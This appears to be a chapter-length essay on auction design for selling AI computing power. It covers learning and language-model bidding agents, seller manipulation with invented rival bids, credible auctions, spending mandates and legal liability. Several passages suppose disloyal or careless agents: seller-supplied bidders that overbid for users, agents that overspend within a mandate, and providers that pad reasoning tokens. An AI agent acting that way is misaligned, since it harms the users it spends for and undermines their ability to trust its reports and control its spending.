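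An agent buying compute could learn how much its user values a faster answer by occasionally offering a choice between an answer now for 16 cents and a free one in ten minutes. Each reply can halve the range of possible values, so five well-chosen offers would narrow a value between 0 and 32 cents to within a cent. Without such offers the agent has to guess, and it may guess too high. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had language models make choices as travel assistants and found them generally willing to pay more than people are.

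In a truthful auction, a rough estimate of the user's value is often good enough. Suppose the slot is worth 10 cents to Dana, and Omar's bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12 cents. If her agent thinks the slot is worth 8 cents, the mistake matters only when Omar bids between 8 and 10 cents. That happens one time in six, and she then misses an average gain of 1 cent. The mistake therefore costs her an average of a sixth of a cent per auction, or 4 percent of what she would gain with the right value. If the error doubles to 4 cents, the average cost quadruples to two-thirds of a cent.

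Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents have to learn when to act alone and when to defer to their users. A question that would save Dana two-thirds of a cent on one request is not worth ten seconds of her time. But if the same error affects 500 similar requests each month, one answer saves her $3.33 a month. The agent should therefore ask about kinds of request, and only about those that are common or expensive.

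A firm budget makes the job easier still, because only the ratios between values then matter. In the earlier three-round example, Dana valued the slots at 7, 9 and 10 cents, and her bidder used a pacing multiplier of 0.6 to buy the best two within her 8-cent budget. If she had told her bidder the values were 70, 90 and 100 cents, a multiplier of 0.06 would have produced the same bids. So she could just say that an urgent request counts ten times as much as a routine one. This works only while the budget is tight, since a bidder with money to spare bids the stated values in full.

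### Whether to tell the agent the truth

Dana has so far wanted her agent to know her real values, but Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) showed in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* that a user may do better by misleading her agent. They studied two users whose agents bid against each other in the same auction many thousands of times. Each user enters a value at the start, and the agents learn from experience how to bid.

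In the main example, the agents use a rule called *multiplicative weights*. An agent lists the possible bids from zero up to the value its user entered and gives them all equal weight. For each auction, it picks a bid at random, with probability proportional to the bid's weight. Afterwards, it works out what each possible bid would have earned against the rival's bid and shifts weight towards those that would have earned more. Over time, its average regret per auction falls to zero.

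Suppose the auction is second-price, Omar enters 5 cents and Dana enters 10.

1. At first, both agents bid at random. Dana's agent learns that bids above 5 cents always win, while lower bids sometimes lose, and it soon stops making the lower ones.
2. Omar's agent now loses every time. Whether it bids 1 cent or 5, it earns nothing, so its weights stop changing. It keeps choosing bids from the whole range, with a slight preference for higher ones because they won a few of the early auctions.
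3. Dana pays whatever Omar's agent bids, which averages about 2.7 cents in Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation (scaled here to cents). If his agent always bid his full value, she would pay 5.

Now suppose the slot is really worth 4 cents to Dana. If she enters 4, Omar's agent learns to win every auction and she gains nothing. If she enters 10, she wins nearly every auction, pays about 2.7 cents and gains 1.3 cents each time. An even higher number would lower the price slightly, because her agent would bid below 5 cents less often at the start, giving Omar's agent fewer early wins to learn from. When Dana overstates her value in this way, the slot goes to the user who values it less, and welfare falls from 5 cents to 4.

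Vickrey's argument still holds in each auction, since Omar's agent can't do better than bidding his value. But once the agent always loses, it observes nothing that favours that bid over a lower one. Exaggerating is also risky for Dana, because if Omar exaggerates too and enters 9 cents, the price rises to at least 4.5 cents on average, more than the slot is worth to her. Neither user has a number that is best whatever the other enters.

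In a first-price auction, the losing agent continues to learn. Suppose a slot is worth 5 cents to Omar, and Dana's agent wins it with a bid of 3 cents. Omar's agent can learn that a slightly higher bid would have won the slot for less than it is worth to him. It raises its bids, and Dana's agent has to follow until the price reaches about 5 cents. If the slot is worth 4 cents to Dana but she tells her agent it is worth 10, she loses about a cent each time she wins. The result is therefore the same as in a second-price auction with honest bids, and users do best to enter their true values.

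Kolumbus and Nisan proved the second-price result for multiplicative weights, and another common learning rule behaved the same way in simulations. The first-price proof covers *mean-based* rules, which rarely choose a bid that has so far done clearly worse than another, and it assumes that the long-run pattern of bids settles down. Both proofs cover two users with fixed values and no budgets who compete for a single item.

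When several places are for sale, truthful reports may no longer be best, even under first-price rules. The researchers simulated a first-price auction with two places, the second worth half as much as the first, and two users with equal values. One user did best by entering as high a number as possible, and the other by entering about 54 percent of the true value. Together they kept 89 percent of the welfare, compared with 69 percent when both entered their true values. Each user would rather enter the high number, but both lose money if both do so. A queue for computing power has many places, so this case is closer to what an AI provider would face, although the inference auction charges VCG payments rather than first prices.

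The companion paper, *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2021), explains more generally why honest reports can fail to serve the user best. A learning agent responds to its rivals but doesn't account for how its own behaviour affects what they learn. The user can account for this when choosing what to report to the agent. In one example, two firms use agents to decide how much to produce. If one firm understates its costs, its agent produces more, the rival's agent cuts back, and the firm's profit rises by 12.5 percent. But the rival can do the same, and when both firms have settled on their best false reports, each earns 28 percent less than if both had been honest.

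Whether Dana should lie thus depends on how her rivals' agents choose their bids. The pacing bidder for the inference auction adjusts a multiplier rather than learning by trying different bids. When it loses and pays nothing, the multiplier rises back to 1 and it bids the full value that its user entered. If Omar used this bidder, Dana's lie would lead her to pay 5 cents for a slot worth 4. She might still gain if her higher bids made Omar pay more in the auctions he won, because his bidder would then lower its later bids to protect his budget.

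A language-model agent may not fit Kolumbus and Nisan's assumptions either, because a model that has read the rules can work out that it should bid its value without learning this from wins and losses. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. In second-price auctions, GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly its value. If Omar's agent did the same, exaggerating would only cost Dana money. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Llama model mostly bid too low, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to bid too high. Such habits give users a simpler reason to lie. If Dana's agent always bids 80 percent of the value she gives it, she should enter 5 cents to get a bid of 4 cents.

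These are older models, and the tests did not include the thousands of repetitions that the learning result requires. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) also tests language models in auctions that take place only once. Kolumbus and Nisan's second-price result probably does not apply to a model that reasons from the rules. It is more likely to apply to a program that learns only from results, or to a language model that a company has trained by rewarding profitable bids. If a bidder always loses, such training would not favor bidding its true value over bidding less.

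### Typing in a maximum

*Proxy bidding*, which eBay uses, avoids the learning problem. The user enters the most they will pay, and the program bids just enough to stay ahead of the others until the price passes that maximum. The winner pays roughly the second-highest maximum. The table compares proxy bidding with learning agents when the slot is worth 4 cents to Dana and Omar truthfully enters 5.

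| Who bids | Dana enters 4 (the truth) | Dana enters 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning agents, second-price auction | She loses and gains 0 | She pays about 2.7 and gains 1.3 |
| Learning agents, first-price auction | She loses and gains 0 | She pays about 5 and loses 1 |
| Proxy bidding | She loses and gains 0 | She pays about 5 and loses 1 |

Bidders who use proxy bidding on a website have reason to try a different tactic, waiting until the last moment so that rivals have no time to respond. Shah and colleagues reproduced this with GPT-4o in a simulated marketplace. With a fixed closing time, 63 percent of the decisive bids came in the last scheduled period, compared with only 7 percent when late bids extended the auction. Waiting would be pointless in an auction for computing power that keeps bids sealed until the batch closes.

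A maximum for each request isn't tied to the budget, so Dana could still run out of money too early. Users could instead enter one maximum for each kind of request, and a pacing rule could scale all the maximums to fit the budget. If the provider published the rule, users would know how the program uses the numbers they enter.

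## Whose interests the agent serves and what it may spend

A user who gives her agent accurate values also gives them to whoever runs the agent, and that may be the company selling the computing power. Meta already supplies a personal agent, and the auction Zuckerberg proposed would presumably sell time on Meta's own chips. If Meta supplied the bidder as well, its users would have grounds for worry, which rest on four premises:

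1. The company earns more when a user pays more for the same service.
2. The bidder agent holds the highest price the user would pay, because it needs that number to bid.
3. The company collects all the bids and calculates the price.
4. The user sees only her own bid, her place in the queue and her bill.

Together, these premises give the company a reason to raise the bill, the information to judge how far it can go, and little risk that the user finds out. They don't show that it would. Each premise can also be false. A company may care more about keeping a customer for years than about a few extra cents, the user may get her bidder from another firm, or the auction's rules may make cheating unprofitable.

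### A rival who doesn't exist

If Dana bids 10 cents in a sealed second-price auction and the highest losing bid is Omar's 6 cents, she should pay 6 cents. But the seller can tell her that the highest losing bid was 9.5 cents and keep the extra 3.5 cents. Dana can't detect this from her bill, because it would look the same if someone had really bid 9.5 cents.

Akbarpour and Li (2020) developed a theory of this kind of cheating in *Credible Auctions*. They call a departure from the rules *safe* if everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation, meaning that some set of bids from the others would have led an honest auctioneer to the same result. An auction is *credible* if no safe departure earns the seller more than following the rules, a condition the second-price auction does not meet.

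An auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging an elderly customer, who trusted him and bid by post, the full amount of his bid on every lot. Christie's and Sotheby's may legally call out bids that nobody has made. A trade newsletter reported that some online advertising auctioneers raised their minimum prices after the bids had come in.

Harris and colleagues' inference auction is open to the same trick, because its VCG payments depend on bids that the payer never sees. In the earlier example with four requests, a dishonest provider could keep the order of service the same and change only the bills. The last column shows, to within a fraction of a cent, the most it could charge each user and still have an innocent explanation.

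| Request | Bid | Priority | Honest payment | Highest payment with an innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 7 | 1 | 6.00 | 7.00 |
| B2 | 6 | 2/3 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| A1 | 10 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| A2 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A1's user, for example, doesn't know why the request came third. The provider could say that two requests had bid more than 10 cents and a third had bid just under 10. With those bids, A1 would have come third and owed 3.33 cents. Total revenue rises from 10 cents to 14.33 cents, which is everything the four users gain from the auction.

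A bidder can't tell from a single bill whether the seller invented a rival bid, but a regular bidder receives thousands of bills and can experiment. Dana's agent could bid 10 cents in half the auctions, chosen at random, and 8 cents in the rest. If the auction is honest, her bid doesn't affect what Omar does, so she should win at a price below 5 cents equally often with either bid. If the seller charges her 95 percent of whatever she bids, she will pay 9.5 cents when she bids 10 and 7.6 cents when she bids 8. In the earlier example, bidding 8 cents cost her a sixth of a cent on average, so 100 such tests would cost about 17 cents. The test catches a seller only if the invented bids depend on hers. It would miss a secret minimum price that is the same for everybody, like the one researchers inferred behind Amazon's spot prices. It also fails if the seller runs Dana's agent and knows which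 bids are tests.

### Auctions the seller has no reason to rig

In a first-price auction, Dana pays what she bid, whatever anybody else did. If she bids 5 cents and is billed 5.50 cents, she knows the auctioneer broke the rules. Akbarpour and Li proved that, among sealed auctions for one item that earn the seller the most and charge only the winner, the first-price auction is the only credible one. Its drawback is the guesswork described earlier.

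Even in a first-price auction, the seller can try to charge a bidder more than she bid. It could reject Dana's bid of 5 cents and offer her the slot for 8, and she would accept because the slot is worth 10 to her. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) points out that a bidder therefore cannot believably claim that she will pay no more than her bid, and that the format is safe only if she can commit to that limit. Software is well suited to this, because an agent with no authority to spend more than the bid cannot accept a counter-offer.

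A provider knows what it costs to run a chip at a given hour, but bidders don't. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) proves that when the seller's cost is private, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible, though an English auction, in which the price rises until one bidder is left, can still be credible.

The English, or ascending, auction is also the only format that Akbarpour and Li found to be both truthful and credible, among those that earn the seller the most and under some technical conditions. It is credible because the seller doesn't know when a bidder will quit, so pretending that a rival is still bidding could lose the sale. Suppose Dana's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 12 cents, and Omar drops out when the price reaches 6. The seller can sell to Dana for 6 cents at once. If it instead pretends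 that Omar is still bidding and pushes the price to 7, there is a one in six chance that Dana quits first, so it earns only 5.83 cents on average. But if Omar quits at 3 cents, pushing the price to 6 earns 4 cents on average instead of 3. Pretending is profitable at prices below 6 cents, so the auction is credible only if it opens with an announced minimum of 6 cents.

Ascending auctions need many rounds of messages. Raising the price from 6 to 12 cents in steps of a tenth of a cent takes up to 60 rounds, or three seconds if each round takes a twentieth of a second. That is too slow for advertising auctions, which have to finish while a web page loads, but it could be acceptable for a request that will spend several minutes in a queue.

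Akbarpour and Li note that the problem disappears if all bidders announce their bids publicly and at the same time, because then anyone can work out the price. But everyone would also learn what the others are willing to pay, including what Dana would pay to have her lease read before a meeting. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (Ferreira and Weinberg, 2020) presents an auction that delays this disclosure. It uses a *commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope, which hides a number and prevents the sender from changing it later.

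1. Each bidder seals a bid and sends it to the seller, who forwards all the sealed bids to all the bidders.
2. Each bidder opens her bid, and the seller forwards the opened bids too, so that everyone can check the price.

The seller can still enter false bids, but has to choose them before seeing the real ones. That doesn't prevent cheating, because the seller can decide later which of its false bids to open. Suppose there is one real buyer, whose value is equally likely to be 1 cent or 2. An honest seller can earn at most 1 cent on average. A dishonest seller can average 1.5 cents by sealing a false bid of 2. If the buyer bid 2, the seller opens the false bid and collects 2 cents. If the buyer bid 1, the seller leaves the false bid sealed, as though a customer had lost the connection, and collects 1 cent.

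Ferreira and Weinberg's remedy is to fine anyone who leaves a bid sealed and pay the fine to the winner. With a fine of 1 cent, the seller in this example earns nothing when the buyer has bid 1, and the average falls back to 1 cent. They proved that a fine equal to the best minimum price, which would be 6 cents for Dana and Omar, is enough if very high values are rare. If very high values are more common, the fine they use grows with the number of bidders, and for some distributions of values no fine is large enough. Computing requests could be a hard case, since a few may be worth far more than the rest. Honest users also have to put down deposits, which they lose if their agent goes offline between the two steps.

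Selling many slots at once gives the seller more ways to cheat. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (Ganesh and Zhang, 2025) extends the method to a group of problems that includes the sale of several identical items, where the seller can also misstate how many it has. For example, if three users bid 10, 6 and 2 cents for two slots and each winner pays the highest losing bid, selling both slots earns 4 cents. A seller that sees the bids and then claims to have only one slot earns 6 cents and leaves a chip idle. Ganesh and Zhang require a public ledger so that the seller can't show different bidders different lists of bids. They also prove that the two-step auction is not credible outside that group. Their guarantee doesn't cover the inference auction, which allocates places in a queue rather than choosing a set of winners.

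An outside auditor would be simpler. The provider would hand over its complete log of bids, and the auditor would recalculate a sample of the bills. Bidders would not have to publish anything or stay online. However, a provider can bid from accounts in invented names, so the auditor would also have to check that the losing bidders were real customers.

All of these remedies except published bids and an audit assume that the seller doesn't know Dana's value before the auction starts. A seller that also runs her bidder does know it. In an ascending auction, it could push the price to 9.90 without worrying that she will quit. In the sealed-envelope auction, it could set its false bid just below hers. Under first-price rules it wouldn't need a false bid, because its own software decides whether to bid 5 cents for her or 9.50. Published bids and audits don't solve that problem either, because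 they can show that Dana paid what her agent bid, but not that the agent should have bid less.

### The precedent in advertising

Google has already run the auction, the buyers' bidding tool and the sellers' software at the same time. Its ad server, DFP, chooses which advertisement appears on a publisher's page, its exchange, AdX, auctions the space, and Google Ads bids for advertisers. European Union investigators found that since at least 2014 DFP had shared the best competing bid with AdX in advance, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU fines Google €2.95 billion for ad breaches*. They also found that Google Ads avoided competing exchanges and bid mainly on AdX. The European Commission ordered Google to end these practices and its "inherent conflicts of interest", according to *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion over abusive practices in online advertising technology* (2025).

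The second finding is more relevant to personal agents because it concerns a tool that was supposed to work for the buyer. A lawsuit described in AdExchanger's *More details revealed on Project Bernanke and Jedi Blue* alleges something more serious, that Google charged advertisers according to the highest bid, paid publishers according to the lowest, and either kept the difference or used it to raise bids in later auctions. Akbarpour and Li describe the same opportunity in theory, in which a middleman who talks to each side privately can quote the buyer a higher price than the seller asked for.

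On 2 September 2026, US judge Leonie Brinkema declined to separate the businesses. She rejected proposals to make Google sell AdX and publish the code its ad server uses to make the final choice, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). She imposed rules of conduct instead, which the Department of Justice (2026) said require Google to integrate its products closely with its rivals' products. Publishing the code would have let outsiders examine the rules for that final choice, but they would still have needed the bids to check whether Google had followed them.

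### Charging for more thinking than the work needs

A provider can also sell the user more than she needs without raising the price. Most providers charge developers by the token, including tokens for intermediate reasoning that the user may never see. More reasoning always increases the bill and usually makes the answer slightly better.

*Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two providers, each of which can run its model with a little computation or a lot. Each percentage point of accuracy is worth 2 cents to the user, and both providers charge their costs plus 25 percent. Welfare is the value of the answer minus the cost of producing it. All amounts are in dollars.

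| Provider and setting | Accuracy | Value of answer | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, little computation | 70% | 1.40 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.06 | 1.15 |
| First, much computation | 90% | 1.80 | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Second, little computation | 50% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Second, much computation | 95% | 1.90 | 12.50 | −10.60 | 2.50 | −8.10 |

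The extra computation costs the first provider 75 cents but adds only 40 cents of value to the answer, so it is wasteful. But it quadruples the provider's profit, and the user stays because the second provider offers her even less. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved more generally that when users always choose the best offer, the leading provider serves everyone and adds as much computation as it can while still offering more than any rival could.

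The effect was measured in two simulated markets where small open models answered school mathematics questions. In one market, nine models improved their results by generating several answers to a question and picking the one that a scoring program rated highest. When no provider could gain by changing its setting, welfare was 16 percent below its maximum. In the other market, with three models trained to reason step by step, the loss was only about 0.6 percent. The size of the loss therefore depends on the models, and also on assumptions such as the 25 percent margin and a value of 0.8 cents for each percentage point of accuracy.

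Their solution is the reverse auction mentioned at the start, in which providers compete for a user's task. Each provider states the quality it will deliver and its price, and a third party gives the task to the provider whose answer is worth the most to the user after subtracting the price. The user pays the value of the winner's answer minus what the runner-up offered her. In the example, both providers do best to choose little computation and bid their costs. The first offers the user 1.40 − 0.25 = $1.15 and the second offers 1.00 − 0.50 = $0.50, so the first wins and receives 1.40 − 0.50 = $0.90. Its profit is the welfare it creates minus the runner-up's 50 cents, so wasteful computation would reduce its own profit.

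Welfare rises from 80 cents to $1.15, but the user gains only 50 cents, compared with 55 under ordinary pricing, because the auction guarantees her only what the second-best provider could offer. In the simulated markets, users' gains depended on competition. With nine models, the winning provider generated 2 answers per question instead of 16, users gained 29 percent more, and providers' profits fell by 28 percent. With three, users gained 2.8 percent more and the provider's profit tripled. The auction also needs someone to measure quality, which is easy for school mathematics but hard for a holiday plan.

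The model assumes that providers can serve as many requests as they like, which leaves out the shortage that makes an auction for computing power necessary. A provider whose chips are all busy gains little by padding Dana's answer, since it could sell the same tokens to Omar. Padding is then profitable only if it lengthens the queue and raises the price for everybody. A company that controls millions of personal agents might manage this by having each of them run a few more searches. Under a flat subscription, the company has an incentive to do too little, because once Muse's user has paid her $20 for the month, every token she uses costs Meta money.

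### Borrowed agents and agents of one's own

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. A *bring-your-own* agent comes from outside the marketplace and carries its user's instructions from one site to another. A *bowling-shoe* agent, named after the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers, belongs to the marketplace's operator. They expect bowling-shoe agents to be cheaper to set up and better integrated, with access to signals that outsiders don't get. But they also expect these agents to steer users towards what suits the operator and make it harder for them to leave.

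A provider of computing power knows which shared openings are in its cache and how long the queue is, so its own bidder could tell Dana that waiting two minutes would halve her cost. An outside bidder would have to guess, but it could compare several providers, and it would reveal how much she values the computing power only through her bids.

According to Shahidi and colleagues, outside agents save a marketplace the cost of running agents itself and reduce its liability, but deprive it of information about its users and chances to influence them. The marketplace might therefore slow outside agents down or shut them out. A provider that sells places in a queue could slow them discreetly, for instance by giving outside bidders the latest prices a few seconds late.

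An agent supplied by an outside company may not be neutral. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents may be free and ad-supported, or bundled with phones and delivery services, and whoever pays for the agent will want something in return. Many of the companies that could supply agents also sell computing power. A user whose agent comes from OpenAI couldn't be sure that it sends her requests to Meta when Meta is cheaper.

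Providers can reply that they would lose customers if they cheated, and some evidence supports this. Ferreira and Weinberg report that major advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions because of a desire for transparency. The exchanges gave up truthful bidding for an auction their customers could trust. But professional advertisers spend large sums and employ people to study the results. Reputation also depends on someone noticing, and the conduct European investigators found at Google had gone on for over a decade by the time the company was fined.

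Price comparison may protect users better than reputation does. Dana doesn't need to know whether the bid of 9.50 was real if another provider will do the same job for 7 cents. A personal agent can check prices every minute, which no person would do. But the leading provider only has to stay slightly better than the next one, as in the example with two providers, and switching mid-task is expensive because a new provider would have to start from the beginning, while one with the task's history in its cache can skip much of the processing.

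### Limits on what the agent may spend

Dana can't easily verify that her agent is loyal, but she can limit how much a disloyal or careless agent spends. The simplest limit is a cap on each request, but the requests add up. With a cap of 1 cent, an agent that sends 5,000 requests a week can spend $50 on work that should have cost about $10. A cap of $15 a week prevents that, but she needs both caps because, with only the weekly one, a single mistaken bid could use up the whole amount.

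A user who sets a $15 weekly cap might also ask to approve anything above 50 cents. An agent that splits a $1 job into a hundred requests would never need her approval, even if it isn't trying to avoid it, so the threshold should apply to the whole task. If the agent buys from two providers that enforce the weekly cap separately, it can spend $30, so one party, such as her bank or a digital wallet, has to track the total.

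Spending is easier to control in an auction with VCG payments than with ordinary per-token charging. The bid is an upper limit on the payment, so the wallet can set aside that amount in advance and release whatever isn't charged. With per-token pricing, nobody knows the cost until the model has finished writing, so the agent has to set a maximum length for each answer to limit the bill.

Dana should also be able to withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Withdrawal takes effect only when whoever checks the payments learns of it, and bids already in a batch may still win. If the agent has 40 bids of 1 cent waiting, she may owe up to 40 cents after withdrawing its authority. Permissions that expire after a day unless she renews them limit the damage from problems she doesn't notice.

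Payment companies have started to put such limits into a form that others can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, relies on *mandates*, which are instructions carrying the user's digital signature. A user who is present signs for a particular basket at a particular price. Otherwise, she signs conditions in advance, such as what the agent may buy and for how much. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe released the same month, gives the agent a payment token that works only with a named merchant and up to a set amount. In January 2026 Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol, a broader shopping standard that works with its mandates. These systems were built mainly for shopping, and an agent making requests that cost a fifth of a cent each would need a standing mandate.

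Suppose Dana signs a mandate that lets her agent pay Meta up to $15 a week for computing power until the end of December. Before each payment, her bank can check that the signature is hers, that the money is going to Meta, that the mandate hasn't expired and that the week's total is no more than $15. If she later disputes a payment, the mandate shows what she agreed to. But the agent could spend the entire $15 on 7,500 searches for a slightly cheaper lamp, and every payment would pass these checks. The bank cannot tell whether the searches were worth making, whether the model reasoned for longer than it had to, or whether the rival bid that set the price was real.

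The mandate can even make matters worse if the seller can read it. A dishonest seller who sees a signed statement that Dana will pay up to 10 cents for a request knows exactly how high to set the false bid. It would be better for her wallet to keep the limit private and confirm only that each bid is within it. A limit equal to the bid is safe to reveal. It also gives her the commitment that a first-price auction requires, provided that the agent can't ask for a new mandate when the seller makes a counter-offer.

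### Who bears the loss

When an agent overspends, the law generally starts by assuming that its user has made a contract. Nearly every U.S. state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which says that electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. The act's official commentary describes the software as a tool whose user is responsible for the results.

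The act has a narrow exception for mistakes. A person who makes an error in dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 50 cents instead of 5, can cancel the transaction if the system gave her no chance to correct it. She must report the error promptly and must not have benefited from what she received. The exception doesn't cover bad decisions by her own agent. It is also poorly suited to computing power, because the provider has usually delivered the answer before anyone notices the error, and the user can't give it back.

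The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. It too attributes the actions of an automated system to the person who uses it, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But the other party may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

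Courts have been reluctant to undo mistakes made by people's own software. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's highest court in 2020, a fault in a cryptocurrency exchange's systems led one trader's program to sell to other programs at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades, and the court held that this broke its contract with the trader. To decide whether the trader had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program, since the program had no knowledge of its own. By that reasoning, if a provider's auction software accepted an absurd bid from Dana's agent, the provider could probably keep the money unless someone at the company had planned for such errors.

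The table applies these rules to an auction for computing power. Contracts and consumer law could change any of the answers.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| The agent stayed within its mandate but spent the money foolishly | The user |
| The agent broke a limit that the seller could see | The seller |
| The agent broke a private instruction that the seller could not see | The user, who may have a claim against the agent's supplier |
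| The seller invented a rival bid | The seller, if the user can prove it |

A claim against the supplier may not be worth much. Companies usually limit their liability in their terms of service, and a user who has lost $15 is unlikely to sue. She would also have to show that the agent was at fault, although the cause might equally be a vague instruction, a faulty model or misleading information from the seller. In a draft of their chapter, Shahidi and colleagues listed assigning blame among the challenges that agents raise.

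Payment rules don't close this gap. American debit-card holders have limited liability for unauthorised payments, but this protection doesn't cover payments made by someone to whom the customer gave the means of access, until she tells the bank to stop them. If courts treat agents the same way, a user who gives an agent her card details bears the loss until she contacts her bank. Withdrawing permission in the agent's app might not be enough.

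A user whose agent comes from the seller may have a stronger legal position than one who brings her own. If Dana told Meta's agent never to pay more than 5 cents and it bid 50 in Meta's auction, Meta could hardly argue that it could not have known about her instruction. In a similar dispute over a company's responsibility for its software, a British Columbia tribunal in 2024 rejected Air Canada's suggestion that it was not responsible for wrong information from the chatbot on its website. The airline had to compensate the passenger who received it.

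## How language-model agents bid, compete and collude

Spending limits protect Dana from a careless or disloyal agent, but the price she pays also depends on how well her agent bids and what everyone else's agents do. Researchers have tested how well language models bid and how they respond to other agents, mostly in simulated markets where the models trade with copies of themselves.

### Skill in a single auction

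Shah and colleagues tested their five models in seven kinds of auction with three bidders each, and compared the bids with people's bids in published laboratory experiments. Each simulated bidder received a value and an instruction to maximise its expected profit. The table shows how far the average bid was from the theoretical best bid, as a percentage of the average best bid. For example, in a first-price auction with three bidders who maximise expected profit, the best bid is two-thirds of the value.

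| Auction | People | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, private values | 6% | 9% | 10% | 3% | under 1% |
| First-price, private values | 25% | 28% | 24% | 27% | under 1% |
| Second-price, common value | 18% | 41% | 27% | 31% | 15% |
| First-price, common value | 48% | 60% | 54% | 60% | 30% |

A small Llama model, not in the table, was off by at least 32 percent in every auction format. Like people, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had more trouble with first-price auctions than with second-price ones, and mostly bid too high in first-price auctions. With private values, GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, was as accurate in first-price auctions as in second-price ones.

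In a *common-value* auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder has only a rough estimate of that value. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate is usually too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Economists call this the winner's curse, and even GPT-5-mini suffered from it. The value Dana places on having her lease read quickly is private, while a week of chip time that a buyer hopes to resell has something closer to a common value. An agent that bids well to get a lease read may therefore still overpay for chip time to resell.

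The bids improved when the price rose step by step and the agent only had to decide whether to stay in the auction. GPT-4o's error then fell below 1 percent. GPT-5-mini output the correct strategy at the start instead of going through the steps, so the researchers could not record any bids from it.

### Haggling over the last cent

Agents do worse when they have to negotiate. In a *double auction*, buyers and sellers both post offers, and a trade happens when a buyer's offer meets a seller's. The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that small groups of people trading this way soon settle near the competitive price, where buyers want as many units as sellers offer.

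*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated Smith's experiment with language models. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, each with a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. The competitive price was $2.00, at which six trades per round would produce the largest possible total gain of $7.50. Each market ran for five rounds of up to 300 turns, and the researchers ran ten markets per model.

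| Traders | Average trades per round | Average price in the last round | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 to 6.2 | $2.13 | 79 to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 to 5.4 | $2.24 | 58 to 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.2 to 3.8 | $1.82 | 36 to 67% |

None of the markets settled at the competitive price as firmly as Smith's did. The smallest model came closest, but even in the last round its prices varied about three times as much as those of Smith's traders. GPT-5.4 did worst because its agents kept improving their offers by a single cent and rarely accepted one until the gap between buyers and sellers had closed. Rounds often ended before all the profitable trades had been made. A higher limit on turns might have allowed more trades, but hundreds of turns would be impractical for an agent negotiating over a request worth a fifth of a cent. Sealed bids suit such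 agents better because nobody can delay a sale by haggling over the last cent.

### Agents that buy and resell a task

In Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, agents bid for the right to do the next step of a job. The winner buys the unfinished task, does its step and auctions the result to the next agent. Whoever finishes the task collects the reward. An agent's profit is

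resale price − purchase price − cost of the work,

so an agent that makes the task more valuable to later agents earns more, without a manager having to judge its contribution.

An earlier theory of such markets assumed that every agent had an identical rival. If two identical agents each value a task at 88 cents, both bid 88 cents in a second-price auction, and the winner pays 88 cents and makes no profit. So neither has a reason to take part, and no owner would want to release a copy of a profitable agent.

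Having no rival at all is worse. Gemp and colleagues showed this by simulating translators who could translate a French text into Korean, by way of Spanish and English, for 4 cents and earned $1 for a finished translation. The table shows what happens when a stage has only one bidder.

| Auction rule | Winner pays | Previous agent receives | Result with one bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Its own bid | The same amount | The bid, and so the payment, falls towards zero |
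| Second-price | The second-highest bid | The highest bid | The winner pays nothing and the platform pays the previous agent, 88 cents at one stage |
| Credit-conserving second-price | The second-highest bid | The same amount | Nobody pays or receives anything |

Under the first and third rules, the previous agent can't cover its costs and leaves. The stage before then has one fewer bidder, so its price may collapse too, and this can repeat until the whole chain fails. The second rule keeps the chain going only as long as the platform subsidises it.

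The researchers chose the first-price rule for their later experiments and gave each stage several similar agents with different costs. The agents then had to learn how far below a task's value to bid. A small neural network estimated the value of each task from past results, and one of four algorithms chose the fraction of that value to bid.

- *Mirror descent* raises the fraction after a loss and lowers it after a win. With a step of 0.1, an agent that bids 40 cents on an 80-cent task would bid about 44 cents after losing, or 36 after winning.
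- *Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution for the lowest fraction that would win, draws a number from it at random and bids that.
- The *Bayes-optimal* rule uses the same kind of distribution, but picks the fraction with the highest expected profit.
- *PPO*, a general method of reinforcement learning, experiments with different fractions and favours those that earn more than the agent's recent average.

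With two translators per stage, only mirror descent and PPO kept the market working reliably. With four, all the algorithms did.

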